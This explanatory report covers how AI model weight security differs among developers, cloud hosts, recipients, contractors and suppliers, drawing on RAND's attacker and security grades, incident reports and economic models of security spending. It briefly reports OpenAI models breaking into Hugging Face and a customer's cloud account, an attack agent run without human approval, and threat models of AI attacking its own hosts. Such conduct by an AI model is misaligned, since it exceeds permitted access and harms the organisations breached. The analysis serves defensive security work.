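# How Security of AI Model Weights Varies Across Developers, Hosts and Contractors

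## What model weights are, who holds them and how their security is graded

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns in training. A large language model uses them in a very long series of multiplications and additions that turns one piece of text into another. Training adjusts the weights until the results are useful. The finished weights are stored as a set of files, and anyone with those files, suitable software and enough computing hardware can run the model.

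Weight security means keeping the weight files from people who should not have them. Much of this work falls to frontier developers, the companies that train models among the most capable of their time. But other organisations often hold the files too, or hold passwords and keys that could help an attacker reach them. Cloud companies run the models on their machines, some customers and government bodies receive copies, and outside contractors work on developers' systems. These organisations attract different attackers and spend very different sums on defence. A stolen copy works equally well wherever it came from, so heavy spending at one organisation may do little to prevent theft if another protects the same files less well.

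### Why a copy is worth stealing

Training a frontier model costs far more than running a copy. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At that rate, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. Newer models have since overtaken both of these, but the gap is so wide that it would remain large even if the figures were quite inaccurate.

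A thief also skips the data collection and the research. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel on protecting research know-how, points out that a stolen training method is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. A stolen weight file can be used at once by a thief who has the hardware and the model's architecture (the layout of the network before training), which RAND thinks an attacker might infer from the structure of the weights.

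When people use a model through its developer's service, the developer can screen their requests, block dangerous answers and close accounts. These safeguards run on the developer's machines, so they don't travel with the weights. Developers also train models to refuse some requests. This training does travel with the weights, but whoever holds them can weaken it by training the model further, which is called fine-tuning. RAND concludes that abuse without restrictions or monitoring then becomes "eminently feasible", though it didn't test this, and running a frontier model at scale still takes a lot of hardware. Nobody can recall a copy once it has leaked. By early 2024 RAND counted at least one case, arguably two (Meta's Llama and a model from the French company Mistral), in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked permanently.

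Weights are easier to protect than most of a developer's other secrets, which is partly why RAND chose to study them. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and training data often comes from public web pages or commercial sellers. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so copying them is slower and easier to detect. Most people who work with a model also never need to read the whole file.

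None of this applies to weights a developer has published. Once anyone can download a model, guarding one copy achieves nothing, and RAND leaves such models out. Whether to publish is a separate decision about risk, and a company may well publish one model and guard another.

### Makers, holders and organisations with access only

The organisations involved fall into three groups, according to what an intruder would find there.

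Developers, large and small, make the weights. They have the originals, usually in several copies, along with the code, the training data and the staff who understand how these work together.

Other organisations hold copies of weights they did not make. Hosts are cloud and inference companies that store or run the files on their own machines (inference means running a trained model). Recipients are customers, research partners and government bodies that get their own copy.

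The remaining organisations have only access or credentials. They include data contractors whose workers write or grade training examples, testers who probe a model for faults, and suppliers whose software runs inside a developer's systems. An intruder at one of these firms would normally find no weight file, but might find a password, a key or a software update channel that leads to one.

Some companies belong to more than one group. Google, for example, trains its own models and rents out machines on which others run theirs. RAND wrote for developers and did not group organisations this way, though it did include suppliers and vendors among the routes an attacker might use.

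Weight access means being able to copy the files that contain a model's weights. Model access means being able only to send the model inputs and read its outputs, as any paying user does. RAND describes two ways an attacker with only model access could try to capture the value of the weights. In extraction, the attacker reconstructs the weights from the model's outputs. In distillation, the attacker trains a second model to imitate the first, without obtaining the original weights. In 2024, the experts RAND consulted agreed mainly that the feasibility of such AI-specific attacks was very uncertain.

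Theft of weights is also different from a leak. Theft is taking weights without permission, whether by an outsider or by an employee who is allowed to use the model but not to copy it. A leak is the release of weights by someone with permission to hold them, such as a research partner who posts them online. Both can do the same harm, but they require different defences. Locks and monitoring work against thieves, while preventing leaks depends mostly on whom the developer gives the weights to and on what terms. Many breaches are neither, because the intruder takes customer records, source code or a password rather than the weights. These breaches still do damage and may bring the intruder closer to the weights.

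### How RAND grades attackers and defences

Calling a system secure means little without naming the attacker. RAND's report supplies a scale for both sides.

RAND interviewed 32 people for its report (the concluding chapter gives 31). Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. The others came from national security agencies, the security industry, independent AI work and the study of insider threats. From the interviews and published sources, RAND compiled 38 attack vectors, meaning ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. Four categories cover ordinary digital break-ins: running hostile code, taking over credentials, breaking access controls and bypassing them. The other five are AI-specific attacks, difficult forms of access to data or networks (such as wiretaps), physical intrusion, supply-chain attacks, and human intelligence,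 which includes bribery, extortion and planting a job candidate. RAND generally required a real example before listing a vector. It also included some vectors that most of the experts who commented considered new but likely, and a few for which several experts vouched for unpublicized cases.

It then defined five grades of attacker by "operational capacity", or OC:

| Grade | People and time | Budget | Typical attackers |
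|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited skill, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; stronger groups on low-priority jobs |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with fewer resources | Up to $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
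| OC4 | 100 specialists, one year, with state support | Up to $10 million | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies in routine operations |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, with state support | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states put first |

With help from experts, RAND scored every attack vector for each grade of attacker, from 1 (at most a 20 percent chance of success) to 5 (more than 80 percent). The scores assume that the target is an average technology company with basic protection, and they count any useful step towards the weights as success, even if the attacker is still far from obtaining them. Bribery scores 1 for the two lowest grades, 4 for OC3 and OC4, and 5 for OC5. Placing a candidate in a job scores 1 up to OC3, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. Reaching an additional, less secure copy of sensitive data scores 2 for an amateur and 5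 by OC4, so storing a model's files in many places puts it at greater risk.

The five security levels, SL1 to SL5, match the attacker grades, so a system at SL3 can probably thwart an OC3 attacker. RAND placed each security measure at the lowest level where the matching attacker had a realistic chance of using the attack that the measure guards against, then adjusted the lists with the experts. Each level also includes all the measures from the levels below it.

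SL1 is normal good practice, with multifactor login, access logs, encryption and a reputable cloud provider. RAND thinks it reliably stops only the most trivial attackers. At SL2, the weights are stored only on servers, the security team reviews every new supplier, and an outside firm tests the defences. SL2 is not designed to stop insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks at that level.

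At SL3, the weights are stored in a few central places, and staff reach them only through interfaces that make them hard to copy. RAND suggests allowing at most 100 people access with limited output, 50 direct access on an isolated network, and 20 the ability to make copies. It also calls for a programme to counter insider threats through background checks, training and reporting. Suppliers that could reach sensitive material must match the developer's own security, and no third-party service may have access to the weights.

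The size of the files helps protect them at those interfaces. In one version, researchers may run any code they like on a server that releases at most 400 kilobytes an hour, so a one-terabyte file would take about 285 years to copy. Thieves could use less than the full file, because a compressed version of the weights keeps much of the performance and a portion of some models might be dangerous by itself. RAND therefore advises defenders to plan as though the file were a tenth of its real size or smaller. Copying a tenth would still take about 28 years. RAND concedes that the approach will stop working if much smaller models become dangerous enough to steal.

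At SL4, the weights sit on physically isolated machines with only a few managed connections to the outside, and traffic passes through specialised hardware that cannot run arbitrary code. RAND also asks for a security team of about 100 people. It suspects that a standard cloud service could not meet the storage requirements.

SL5 keeps the weights on a completely isolated network, except in production, where tamper-proof modules would use the weights to answer queries but could not release them. RAND knew of no such module in 2024 and judged SL5 unattainable at the time. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which draws on more than 20 industry, government and security experts, still lists designing and building one among the field's ten most important tasks.

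### Why one organisation can stand at several levels

RAND assigns a security level to a system, and one company may run several systems that contain the same weights. RAND considered five environments, which differ considerably in who needs access to the files.

During training, software constantly updates the weights, so it needs write access to them. In the research environment, staff study and fine-tune finished models, and they often want to read the weights directly. RAND notes that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and for interpretability (the study of how a model works inside), give full access and so fall short of SL3. Internal deployment serves the developer's own staff. A public API, which receives requests from outside customers' programs, has to stay online, but it only needs to accept and return text, which leaves a narrow interface to secure.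 On-premises deployment puts the model on machines that a separate organisation runs.

A developer could therefore run its public service at SL3 while its researchers work at SL2, and a copy on a customer's premises may be at whatever level the customer maintains. A thief needs only one copy, and RAND warns that a less secure one defeats otherwise comprehensive protection. It also warns that extra investment against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another. When a company claims a level, it is useful to ask which copies the claim covers.

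On-premises deployment fits the scheme badly because RAND calls for a clear policy at SL4 that third parties never get access to the weights, yet the customer keeps the machine that holds them in its own building. At SL5 RAND's answer is the sealed module, which would in effect let the customer use the model without access to the weights. Until someone builds one, a developer that ships weights to a customer depends largely on that customer's security.

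### How far the grades can be trusted

The scores pool expert judgement, and RAND describes them as a rough "center of mass" rather than mathematical averages. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors. They largely agreed about digital break-ins and about what belongs in SL1 and SL2, but they disagreed about the higher levels, so the scale is least reliable at the levels meant to stop states. Some experts thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

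RAND also suspects that its estimates are too low, because many of the national security experts told it that the vast majority of top-end state attacks they knew of had never become public. The attacker grades may also become outdated, since they are based on people, months and dollars, which will measure an attacker's ability less accurately if AI tools take over more of the work. Gekker and colleagues already ask for threat models in which an AI system attacks the infrastructure that hosts it. Even so, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted both scales unchanged in July 2026.

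The levels are benchmarks, and nobody certifies that an organisation has reached one. RAND says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. An organisation could adopt every measure on a list but carry some of them out badly, and a developer that cites the levels in its public commitments is grading itself. Gekker and colleagues say audit protocols for AI companies still need to be developed. They have a stake in this, which they disclose, because three of them work for Irregular, a firm that sells security assessments and audits to frontier developers. One of the three, Dan Lahav, also co-wrote RAND's 2024 report. But that report supports their point, since it names no assessor and sets no pass mark.

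## How the threat differs by type of organisation

RAND's grades measure what an attacker can do. Whether anyone would attack a particular organisation depends on what it holds and whom an attacker could reach through it. A state agency might spend a year trying to break into a frontier developer and ignore a retailer that only pays to use a model, while a criminal who sells stolen accounts might prefer the retailer.

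In the table, D marks an entry based on a reported incident or an official accusation involving AI. E marks an entry based on incidents at other firms with similar kinds of access. I marks an inference from what such an organisation usually holds and from RAND's scores. The second column describes the usual case and has no marks.

| Organisation | What it holds | Who has reason to target it | Likeliest route in | What a breach would yield |
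|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | Original weights, code, data, know-how | Rival firms after its models' abilities (D); OC3 to OC5 after the weights (I) | Model access (D); staff and their credentials (I) | An imitation of the model (D); know-how (D); source code (E); weights (I) |
| Small developer | Its own weights and code; paid accounts with other firms | OC1 and OC2 (I); stronger attackers if it leads to a larger firm (I) | Outdated software, exposed credentials (I) | Its weights; use of its accounts (I) |
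| Cloud or inference host | Copies of several developers' weights; customer accounts | OC3 to OC5 (I) | A customer's account (D); shared hardware (I) | Use of an account (D); several developers' weights (I) |
| Recipient running its own copy | A complete copy of the weights | OC1 and OC2, without choosing targets (D); OC4 and OC5 if the model is unpublished (I) | A server open to the internet (D) | Use of the model (D); weights (I) |
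| Data contractor | Training examples, instructions, logins to a developer's tools | OC2 and OC3 (I); OC4 where its logins reach further (E) | Stolen staff credentials (E) | Data and know-how (I); a way into the developer (E) |
| Outside tester | Access to models, perhaps unreleased ones; lists of their faults | OC3 and OC4 (I) | Staff and their credentials (I) | Model access; the faults (I) |
| Software supplier | Code or services inside customers' systems | OC3 to OC5 (E) | A flaw in its product (D); tampering with its code (E) | A way into many customers (E); weights (I) |

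No entry for the theft of weights is marked D. In the documented attacks on AI organisations, the attackers gained something less than the weights, such as the use of a model or an account. Many state operations never become public, so the lack of a documented theft doesn't show that none has happened.

### What the feasibility scores show

RAND gave no separate scores for hosts, contractors or testers. It assumed an average technology company at SL1, so its scores probably fit a typical small developer or contractor better than a frontier developer well above that level. An organisation below SL1 would do worse than the scores indicate.

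RAND's scores give a fair idea of how quickly the options widen as attackers improve. Amateurs (OC1) have a better than 20 percent chance of success, shown by a score above 1, on ten attack vectors. Their chance is about even on three of these: attacking software that the owner has not updated, tricking employees, and using passwords or keys that someone left exposed. Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) score above 1 on 29 vectors. RAND counts eight vectors in its text that are likely to be feasible only at OC4 or OC5, although its table contains nine. Six of the nine involve people or buildings, such as planting a job candidate or breaking in with weapons. An organisation of no interest to any state can set the nine aside, but it still has to deal with most of the list.

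Each score gives the chance that a single operation succeeds, and RAND points out that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. If each attempt independently has a 10 percent chance of success, which is compatible with a score of 1, the chance that at least one of twenty attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. A firm with a score of 1 can therefore still face a high risk if weak attackers target it constantly.

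The experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. This applies to every row of the table because every organisation has staff. Their opinions varied widely on supply-chain attacks, physical intrusion and human intelligence, so the entries for suppliers and states are less certain than those for amateurs and criminals.

### Developers

A large frontier developer has something that attackers at every level of capability want. The best-documented campaigns against such companies needed only access to the models, not a break-in. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that three American security agencies accused six China-based AI firms of using large-scale distillation to extract capabilities from the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. In 2024 RAND had given distillation a score of only 2 for OC3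 and OC4 attackers, while warning that this kind of attack could change very rapidly.

If the accusation is right, there is strong demand abroad for what these models can do. The effect on the risk of theft is less clear. A rival has less reason to risk a break-in if imitation gets it most of what it wants, but may have more reason if it finds the imitation inferior or loses access to the original.

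Someone who wants the weights would probably start with the developer's staff. Tricking employees and turning a small foothold into wider access both score 5 at OC3. These scores assume SL1, and a developer that tightly limits access to the weights would be harder to steal from. But RAND lists Google and Microsoft among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. The criminal group Lapsus$ stole source code from Microsoft in 2022.

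A small developer's weights are usually less capable than frontier models, and often less valuable than models that anyone can download. Most of its attackers will therefore probably be OC1 or OC2, using whichever easy route is open. Criminals may still want its cloud accounts. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Google's threat researchers and its security firm Mandiant found criminals breaking into companies' cloud accounts, running AI models on them and reselling the access. One reseller advertised unlimited use for about $60 a month, when a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. An attacker supplying that service made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and left the victim owing nearly a million dollars.

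The victims included financial, retail, technology and transport companies, so an organisation can attract this sort of attacker without training models, just by holding a working key to someone else's. The thieves gained access to models but did not get the weights. Some also searched code repositories and databases for more credentials or created hidden accounts for later use. The same search at a small developer could turn up its weight files or a login at a larger partner, although this is an inference from the documented searches.

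### Hosts and recipients

A host often holds copies of weights from several developers, so it is an attractive target for anyone who wants more than one model. Developers also have to trust the host. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) places the trust boundary at the rented machine, where the developer controls the software that serves its model and the cloud company controls the physical hardware, the connections between machines and who else rents nearby. The developer can't inspect most of what the cloud company controls.

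Model weights become more exposed when a model goes into service. During training, they sit in a few tightly managed clusters. Afterwards, the developer loads fixed copies onto many rented machines, where they stay in memory for long periods. Jain and colleagues conclude that an attacker with access to the hardware or to a neighbouring machine might be able to copy them from memory. They rely on laboratory demonstrations and are proposing their own defence, so their work establishes that such an attack is possible but not how often it happens.

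Known incidents at hosts have been more ordinary. They include the breaches at the inference company Fireworks, discussed below. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports another, in which the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, also got into a customer's account on the cloud platform Modal. Access to one account is far less than control of the platform. RAND's grades are for human attackers, so none of them fits these models.

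A recipient has a complete copy of the weights on its own premises or in its own cloud account, so a successful intruder could take them all at once. The attackers we can observe are mostly indiscriminate. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a decoy that researchers at the security company Symantec set up to look like an unprotected AI service. It received more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most of the requests were attempts to find models, use stolen keys or locate exposed configuration files. One visitor sent the full instructions for an AI agent meant to use the stolen model to plan and carry out further attacks.

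These attackers wanted free computing and anonymity. They had no evident interest in copying weights, and many self-hosted models probably run published weights that nobody needs to steal. The same scanners would find a government office's or research partner's server if someone left it open, but if that server held an unpublished frontier model, a state that learned of the copy would also have good reason to try to steal it. The point about states is an inference from the copy's value, and no documented case supports it.

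### Contractors, testers and suppliers

Data contractors have the training examples their workers write, the instructions that tell workers what a good answer looks like, and logins to the developer's tools. Rivals might want the examples and instructions. The logins are useful to attackers whose real target is the developer. Similar attacks have happened outside AI. Attackers based in China broke into the network of the US Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency, with a credential they had stolen from a subcontractor, and the breach affected tens of millions of background-check records.

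Outside testers are a smaller group with more sensitive access. A tester may use a model before its release, and its notes may describe how to get around the model's safeguards. A thief could use that access or those notes without copying the model's weights. The incident over Anthropic's Mythos model, discussed below, also involved access without a copy of the weights. The table's entries for testers are all inferences, and the grade of attacker would depend heavily on how much access the tester has.

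Software suppliers are different because one successful attack can reach many customers. RAND treats suppliers of equipment and services, suppliers of code, and vendors with access to information as three separate attack vectors. The first two each score 1 for amateurs, 2 at OC2, 4 at OC3 and 5 at the two state grades, OC4 and OC5. Vendors with access to information score lower, rising from 1 for amateurs to 4 at OC5. A plausible reason is that tampered code already runs inside the customer's network, while a vendor's files may contain nothing that helps an attacker get closer to the weights.

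Software supply-chain attacks have a long history in other industries. RAND cites the SolarWinds hack, which affected Microsoft, Intel, Cisco and parts of the US government, and a malicious addition to a popular open-source package that went unnoticed for nearly two months and 8 million downloads. In the AI industry, Help Net Security reports that an attacker exploited a flaw in LiteLLM, software that companies place between their own systems and the AI models they use, without needing to tamper with the supplier's code.

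The two RAND reports differ on how much skill a software supply-chain attack takes. The experts in the 2024 report thought it unlikely that an amateur could manage one. In the 2026 report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put it among the attacks feasible at every grade. Such attacks may have become easier. The difference may also come from the change of subject, since the later experts were considering the theft of know-how, or from the method, since they gave yes-or-no ratings that the researchers then converted to the five-point scale. Only one of the 20 experts listed supply-chain attacks as an area of expertise.

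### When the attacker is the home government

Most of RAND's analysis of state attackers assumes a foreign government that wants to copy the weights secretly. But RAND warns that protecting weights will be significantly harder for developers in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for domestic cyber or physical operations. It doesn't name these countries or adjust its scores for them.

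A state operating abroad risks arrests, exposure and retaliation. RAND's scores reflect these risks because they include the attacker's willingness to go ahead. An armed break-in scores only 2 at OC4, and a military takeover scores 2 even at OC5, although RAND thinks seizing a facility would not be especially difficult for a state. At home, most of these deterrents disappear. The government already controls the police and the borders, and it may be able to compel telephone companies and software suppliers to help. On the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers broke into data centres across the country and held resisting employees at gunpoint.

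Many of the usual defences, such as encryption and monitoring, help against a thief who has to stay hidden but do much less against officials who can order the staff to open the system. A developer in a country where officials can do this should probably assume that the scores for physical intrusion, wiretaps and extortion are too low.

The same reasoning applies to copies held abroad, though RAND doesn't discuss this case. If a developer rents machines in another country, that country's government can act against the data centre on its own soil. The location of a host or recipient can therefore matter as much as its security budget.

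### Why know-how spreads further than weights

So far the main target has been the weight files, but a developer also has to protect its knowledge of how to make them, which is the subject of the 2026 RAND report. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this knowledge "algorithmic insights", meaning new techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. It includes ways to design a network, select training data, improve a model after its main training and run it more cheaply. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of language-model performance about every eight months.

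The report lists 44 attack vectors, of which 38 come from the 2024 study and six are new. Three of the new ones involve watching or listening: surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, and reading over someone's shoulder. The fourth is former employees, and the fifth is elicitation, which means drawing out secrets in an apparently innocent conversation. In the sixth, an attacker poisons training data so that a model later passes on secrets.

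Surveillance and eavesdropping are of little use for stealing model weights, which can take up terabytes, but they can reveal a good idea, which may take only a few sentences to explain. Workshop participants said that the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, is compact enough to leak in a casual conversation at a party. There seems to be no strong link between an insight's value and how hard it is to steal.

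More people also need access to know-how than to weights, since engineers can't apply a training method without knowing what it is. The method ends up in code, design documents, chat messages, slides and people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention Google Docs, Notion and Confluence as tools that accumulate such documentation, so a software supplier may hold a developer's methods without holding any of its weights. A data contractor may learn part of a method from the instructions it follows, such as strategies for cleaning and choosing data, which the report counts as insights. Employees also take knowledge with them when they leave. In a 2025 indictment, US prosecutors accused a Chinese national who worked for a large American technology company of uploading its proprietary information and leaving to start his own company.

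The report's five security levels for insights correspond to the same five attacker grades and are additional to the levels for weights. The first level adds little to ordinary good practice. At the second, a company shares sensitive research only with the teams that need it. At the third, it divides that research into formal compartments and bans personal devices for AI research. By the fourth, it uses encryption to separate the compartments so that no single insider can collect everything, and it restricts its employees' foreign travel. At the fifth, staff can no longer work remotely on the protected insights and may have to live on site.

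A company may reasonably choose different security levels for its weights and its know-how. The report gives the example of one that aims for level 4 on weights and level 2 on know-how because it thinks the weights are more likely to be targeted. Level 2 is not meant to stop insiders or organised criminals, so such a company might never lose a weight file and still lose the methods behind it to a departing engineer or a hacked chat account. Protecting know-how better than weights also leaves a gap, because a thief who gets the weights can work out some of the methods from them.

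The experts worried most about human intelligence (spying through people), ahead of any purely technical attack. This is believable, since people carry know-how with them and pass it on in conversation. But only one of the 20 experts listed AI research as an area of expertise, so their views on what spies can do are better founded than their views on how much a rival laboratory could gain from an overheard idea.

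### Whether small organisations face only weak attackers

Top-priority state operations (OC5) are rare and expensive, so a small company with unremarkable models and no important partners is a poor target for one. This partly supports the common assumption that small organisations can manage with light security because no serious attacker would bother with them.

A small firm that offers a way into a larger organisation can face the same attackers as that organisation. In RAND's collection of past attacks, intruders reached the financial data of 110 million customers of the American retailer Target through its heating and ventilation system. Lapsus$ got into Okta, which manages logins for other companies, through an outside vendor, and from there, by RAND's account, could reach 366 more companies. Stuxnet, the operation that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, reportedly attacked five vendors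 first and used several front companies to get one mechanic into the plant.

An example with invented numbers shows why an attacker would go through a supplier. Suppose a direct attack on a developer has a 10 percent chance of success. An attacker has a 70 percent chance of getting into a supplier and, once inside, a 30 percent chance of getting from there to the developer. The indirect route then succeeds 0.7 × 0.3 = 21 percent of the time, about twice as often as the direct one. With three such suppliers, the chance that at least one attempt works is 1 − 0.79³, or roughly 51 percent, if the attempts are independent. In practice, one failed attempt might alert everyone else. The developer's own defences affect only the 10 and 30 percent figures, and spending more on defences against direct attack may not change the 30 percent at all.

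States have the capacity to go after model weights indirectly, through a contractor. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and breaking into a small contractor would take a fraction of the resources of one such operation.

RAND chose its cases to show that these attacks happen, and they don't show how often. None ended in the theft of a model's weights. In each case the attackers also found a usable connection, which many suppliers don't offer. A contractor whose workers use a separate labelling website, with no path to the developer's internal systems, carries much less of the developer's risk than one whose staff have accounts on those systems. A 50-person contractor with such accounts could therefore face stronger attackers than an independent AI company ten times its size. The developer largely controls this exposure because it decides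 whether to grant the accounts.

Weak attackers are also more capable than they were, because an amateur can now hand much of the work to a model whose owner pays for the computing. Symantec's researchers say that the agent their decoy caught "lowers the skill required to run a broad exploitation campaign". Its instructions allowed it to take up to 100,000 steps without asking a person for approval.

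## Why organisations spend unequally on security

A company usually decides how much to spend on security by weighing the cost against its own potential losses from a breach. Two firms with the same vulnerability may therefore protect it very differently, because one has far more to lose. Economists worked out much of this reasoning in the early 2000s for ordinary computer systems and other shared risks. Most of it applies to model weights, though some of the assumptions fit poorly.

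### What a single firm has reason to spend

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, consider one firm with one set of information to protect. If the firm adds no security, an attack succeeds with probability v, which they call its vulnerability. L is the loss from a breach multiplied by the probability that anyone attacks at all. The firm can spend an amount z to reduce the chance that an attack succeeds. In the simplest version of their model, that chance becomes

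S(z) = v / (αz + 1)

where α measures how much each dollar of security achieves. The first dollars help most, and no amount of money brings the risk to zero. The firm's total cost is its expected loss plus its spending, S(z)L + z. This total is lowest when one more dollar of security saves exactly one dollar of expected loss, which happens when vαL / (αz + 1)² = 1. Solving for z gives the best amount to spend:

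z* = (√(vαL) − 1) / α

When vαL is 1 or less, the firm should spend nothing beyond its existing precautions. When vαL is well above 1, optimal spending grows roughly with the square root of the potential loss, L, so a firm with four times as much to lose should spend a little more than twice as much.

Gordon and Loeb also found that, for two broad families of functions, a firm should never spend more than 1/e (about 37 percent) of vL, the loss it would expect without extra security. The formula above belongs to one of these families, and its limit is lower, at 25 percent.

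Gordon and Loeb's 37 percent ceiling on security spending depends on firms being able to buy security in small amounts, with no fixed starting cost. If a firm expects to lose $200 million and the only useful protection is a $150 million package that removes nearly all the risk, it should buy the package, at 75 percent of the expected loss. A physically isolated data centre is closer to that package than to security bought in small amounts. Gordon and Loeb left open whether the ceiling holds for other smooth functions relating spending to risk. They also excluded national assets and catastrophic losses, because they assume a firm that cares only about average outcomes. A firm that feared ruin would spend more. So nobody can use the 37 percent figure to show that a developer is spending enough to protect a dangerous model.

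Under their second family of functions, a firm with a very vulnerable system may do best to leave it alone, because fixing it can cost so much that the first dollars achieve almost nothing. In one example, with $400,000 at stake, extra spending is worthwhile only when the vulnerability v is between about 0.1 and 0.7. A small company with old software and dozens of exposed passwords could be in this position, although its managers may simply not have looked for the problems.

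### A developer and its contractor

In this example, which uses invented figures, a developer and a contractor both start with v = 0.2, and α is 0.1 per $1 million spent. Both are certain to be attacked, so L is the loss from a breach.

The developer would lose $1 billion if someone stole its weights. The formula gives its optimal extra spending on security as z* = (√20 − 1) / 0.1, or about $34.7 million, which reduces its breach risk from 20 percent to 4.5 percent. The contractor would itself lose only $50 million. Its vαL is therefore 1, so it spends nothing extra and its risk stays at 20 percent.

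Suppose that the theft would cost society $10 billion. Given that loss, the right amount for an organisation guarding the weights to spend is about $131 million, which leaves a risk of 1.4 percent. If a breach of either firm is enough to lose the weights, and their risks of 4.5 and 20 percent are independent, the joint risk is 1 − (1 − 0.045)(1 − 0.2), or 23.6 percent. The table shows the effects of different changes.

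| Case | Developer spends | Contractor spends | Joint risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm considers only its own loss | $34.7 million | Nothing | 23.6% |
| Only the developer goes to 1.4% | $131 million | Nothing | 21.1% |
| Only the contractor improves, to 4.5% | $34.7 million | $34.7 million | 8.7% |
| Both go to 1.4% | $131 million | $131 million | 2.8% |

If the developer spent an extra $97 million on its own security, the risk would barely change, whereas spending $34.7 million on the contractor's security would reduce it by almost 15 percentage points.

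The gap between $1 billion and $10 billion is an externality, a loss that falls on others, so the firm leaves it out of its calculations. There are good reasons to expect such a loss when a model is stolen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people who steal a model face none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressures that encourage its developer to deploy it safely. Gekker and colleagues add that a theft could erase years of a country's technological advantage, a loss of which the developer would bear only part. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a related case, in which firms give capable AI agents access to their systems. A firm worried about breaches may deploy less AI than it would without that risk, but still more than is best for society, because customers and partners share the damage.

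In the example, the contractor's neglect hurts the developer as well as the public. Bringing the contractor to 4.5 percent would reduce the developer's expected losses by about $148 million, so the developer could pay the whole $34.7 million bill and still come out $114 million ahead. If developers don't make such deals, the reason must be something other than the cost. A developer may not know how exposed it is, or may be unable to check that the contractor spends the money well. A contractor may also work for several developers, each of which would prefer that another one paid.

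### When several organisations share the result

Free-riding means letting others pay for something that benefits everyone. How much free-riding to expect depends on how the separate efforts combine. Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* distinguishes three ways they can combine: total effort, weakest link and best shot.

With total effort, security depends on the sum of what everyone does, as is roughly the case when several companies maintain the same open-source software. Suppose each company values security at b and pays c for a unit of effort, where b and c can differ between companies. Each company wants the total to rise until one more unit would improve security by only c/b. The company with the highest ratio of benefit to cost therefore wants the largest total, and once it has supplied that much, the others have no reason to add anything, so they free-ride.

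In the best-shot case, only the largest single contribution counts. If one laboratory designs the tamper-proof module that RAND wants for its highest security level and shares the design, a second, slightly worse design adds nothing. Usually the organisation with the most to gain does the work while the rest wait, although they can all end up waiting for each other.

Copies of the same weights are closer to the weakest-link case, in which security depends on whoever does least. A careless holder can't rely on the others' effort, because a thief will take the copy it left exposed. Careful holders gain little by doing more than the careless one, so the organisation with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level for everyone. The fit is imperfect, since a thief may try the strong holder and succeed, and the developer in the table did reduce the joint risk a little by spending more on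 its own.

Even a very rich owner with a strong incentive to protect its secrets can have careless suppliers. Jeffrey Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, cites the F-35 fighter, whose intellectual property alone cost the United States more than $50 billion. The US government had every reason to protect the designs, but Chinese attackers got them partly by breaking into less secure companies in the project and moving on from there. Ladish, who used to work on security at Anthropic, concludes that model weights would be easier to protect if fewer organisations were involved.

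### How neglect spreads

One firm's neglect can also make security a worse investment for its partners. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) explains this with two airlines that must each decide whether to screen luggage. Screening removes the risk from an airline's own bags, but a bomb can still arrive in a bag transferred from the other airline.

In the paper's example, a bomb would cost an airline 1,000 and screening costs 185. An airline that doesn't screen has a 20 percent chance of a bomb in its own luggage. If the other airline doesn't screen, there is also a 10 percent chance that a bag transferred from it brings one. If the other airline screens, an airline should screen too, because it pays 185 to avoid an expected loss of 200. If the other airline doesn't screen, screening still leaves an expected loss of 100 from transferred bags, for a total of 285, while not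 screening has an expected cost of 280. The airline should then not screen, even though both would be better off if both did.

Both outcomes are stable, meaning neither airline gains by changing alone (a Nash equilibrium). Which one occurs depends on what each airline expects the other to do. If screening is expensive enough for one airline and cheap enough for the other, the only stable outcome is for the second to screen and the first not to. This looks more like the AI industry, where a well-funded developer that invests in security and a poorly funded supplier that doesn't may both be acting sensibly from their own point of view.

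Kunreuther and Heal assume that a second disaster adds no further loss. This suits weights quite well, though it is strange for most data, because a second theft of the same file changes little after one permanent leak. The assumption also changes the developer's decision in the earlier example, though only modestly with one contractor. Because there is a 20 percent chance that the contractor loses the weights anyway, the developer's own precautions matter only in the other 80 percent of cases. Its effective loss falls from $1 billion to $800 million, and its best spending falls from $34.7 million to $30 million. The joint risk rises to 24 percent.

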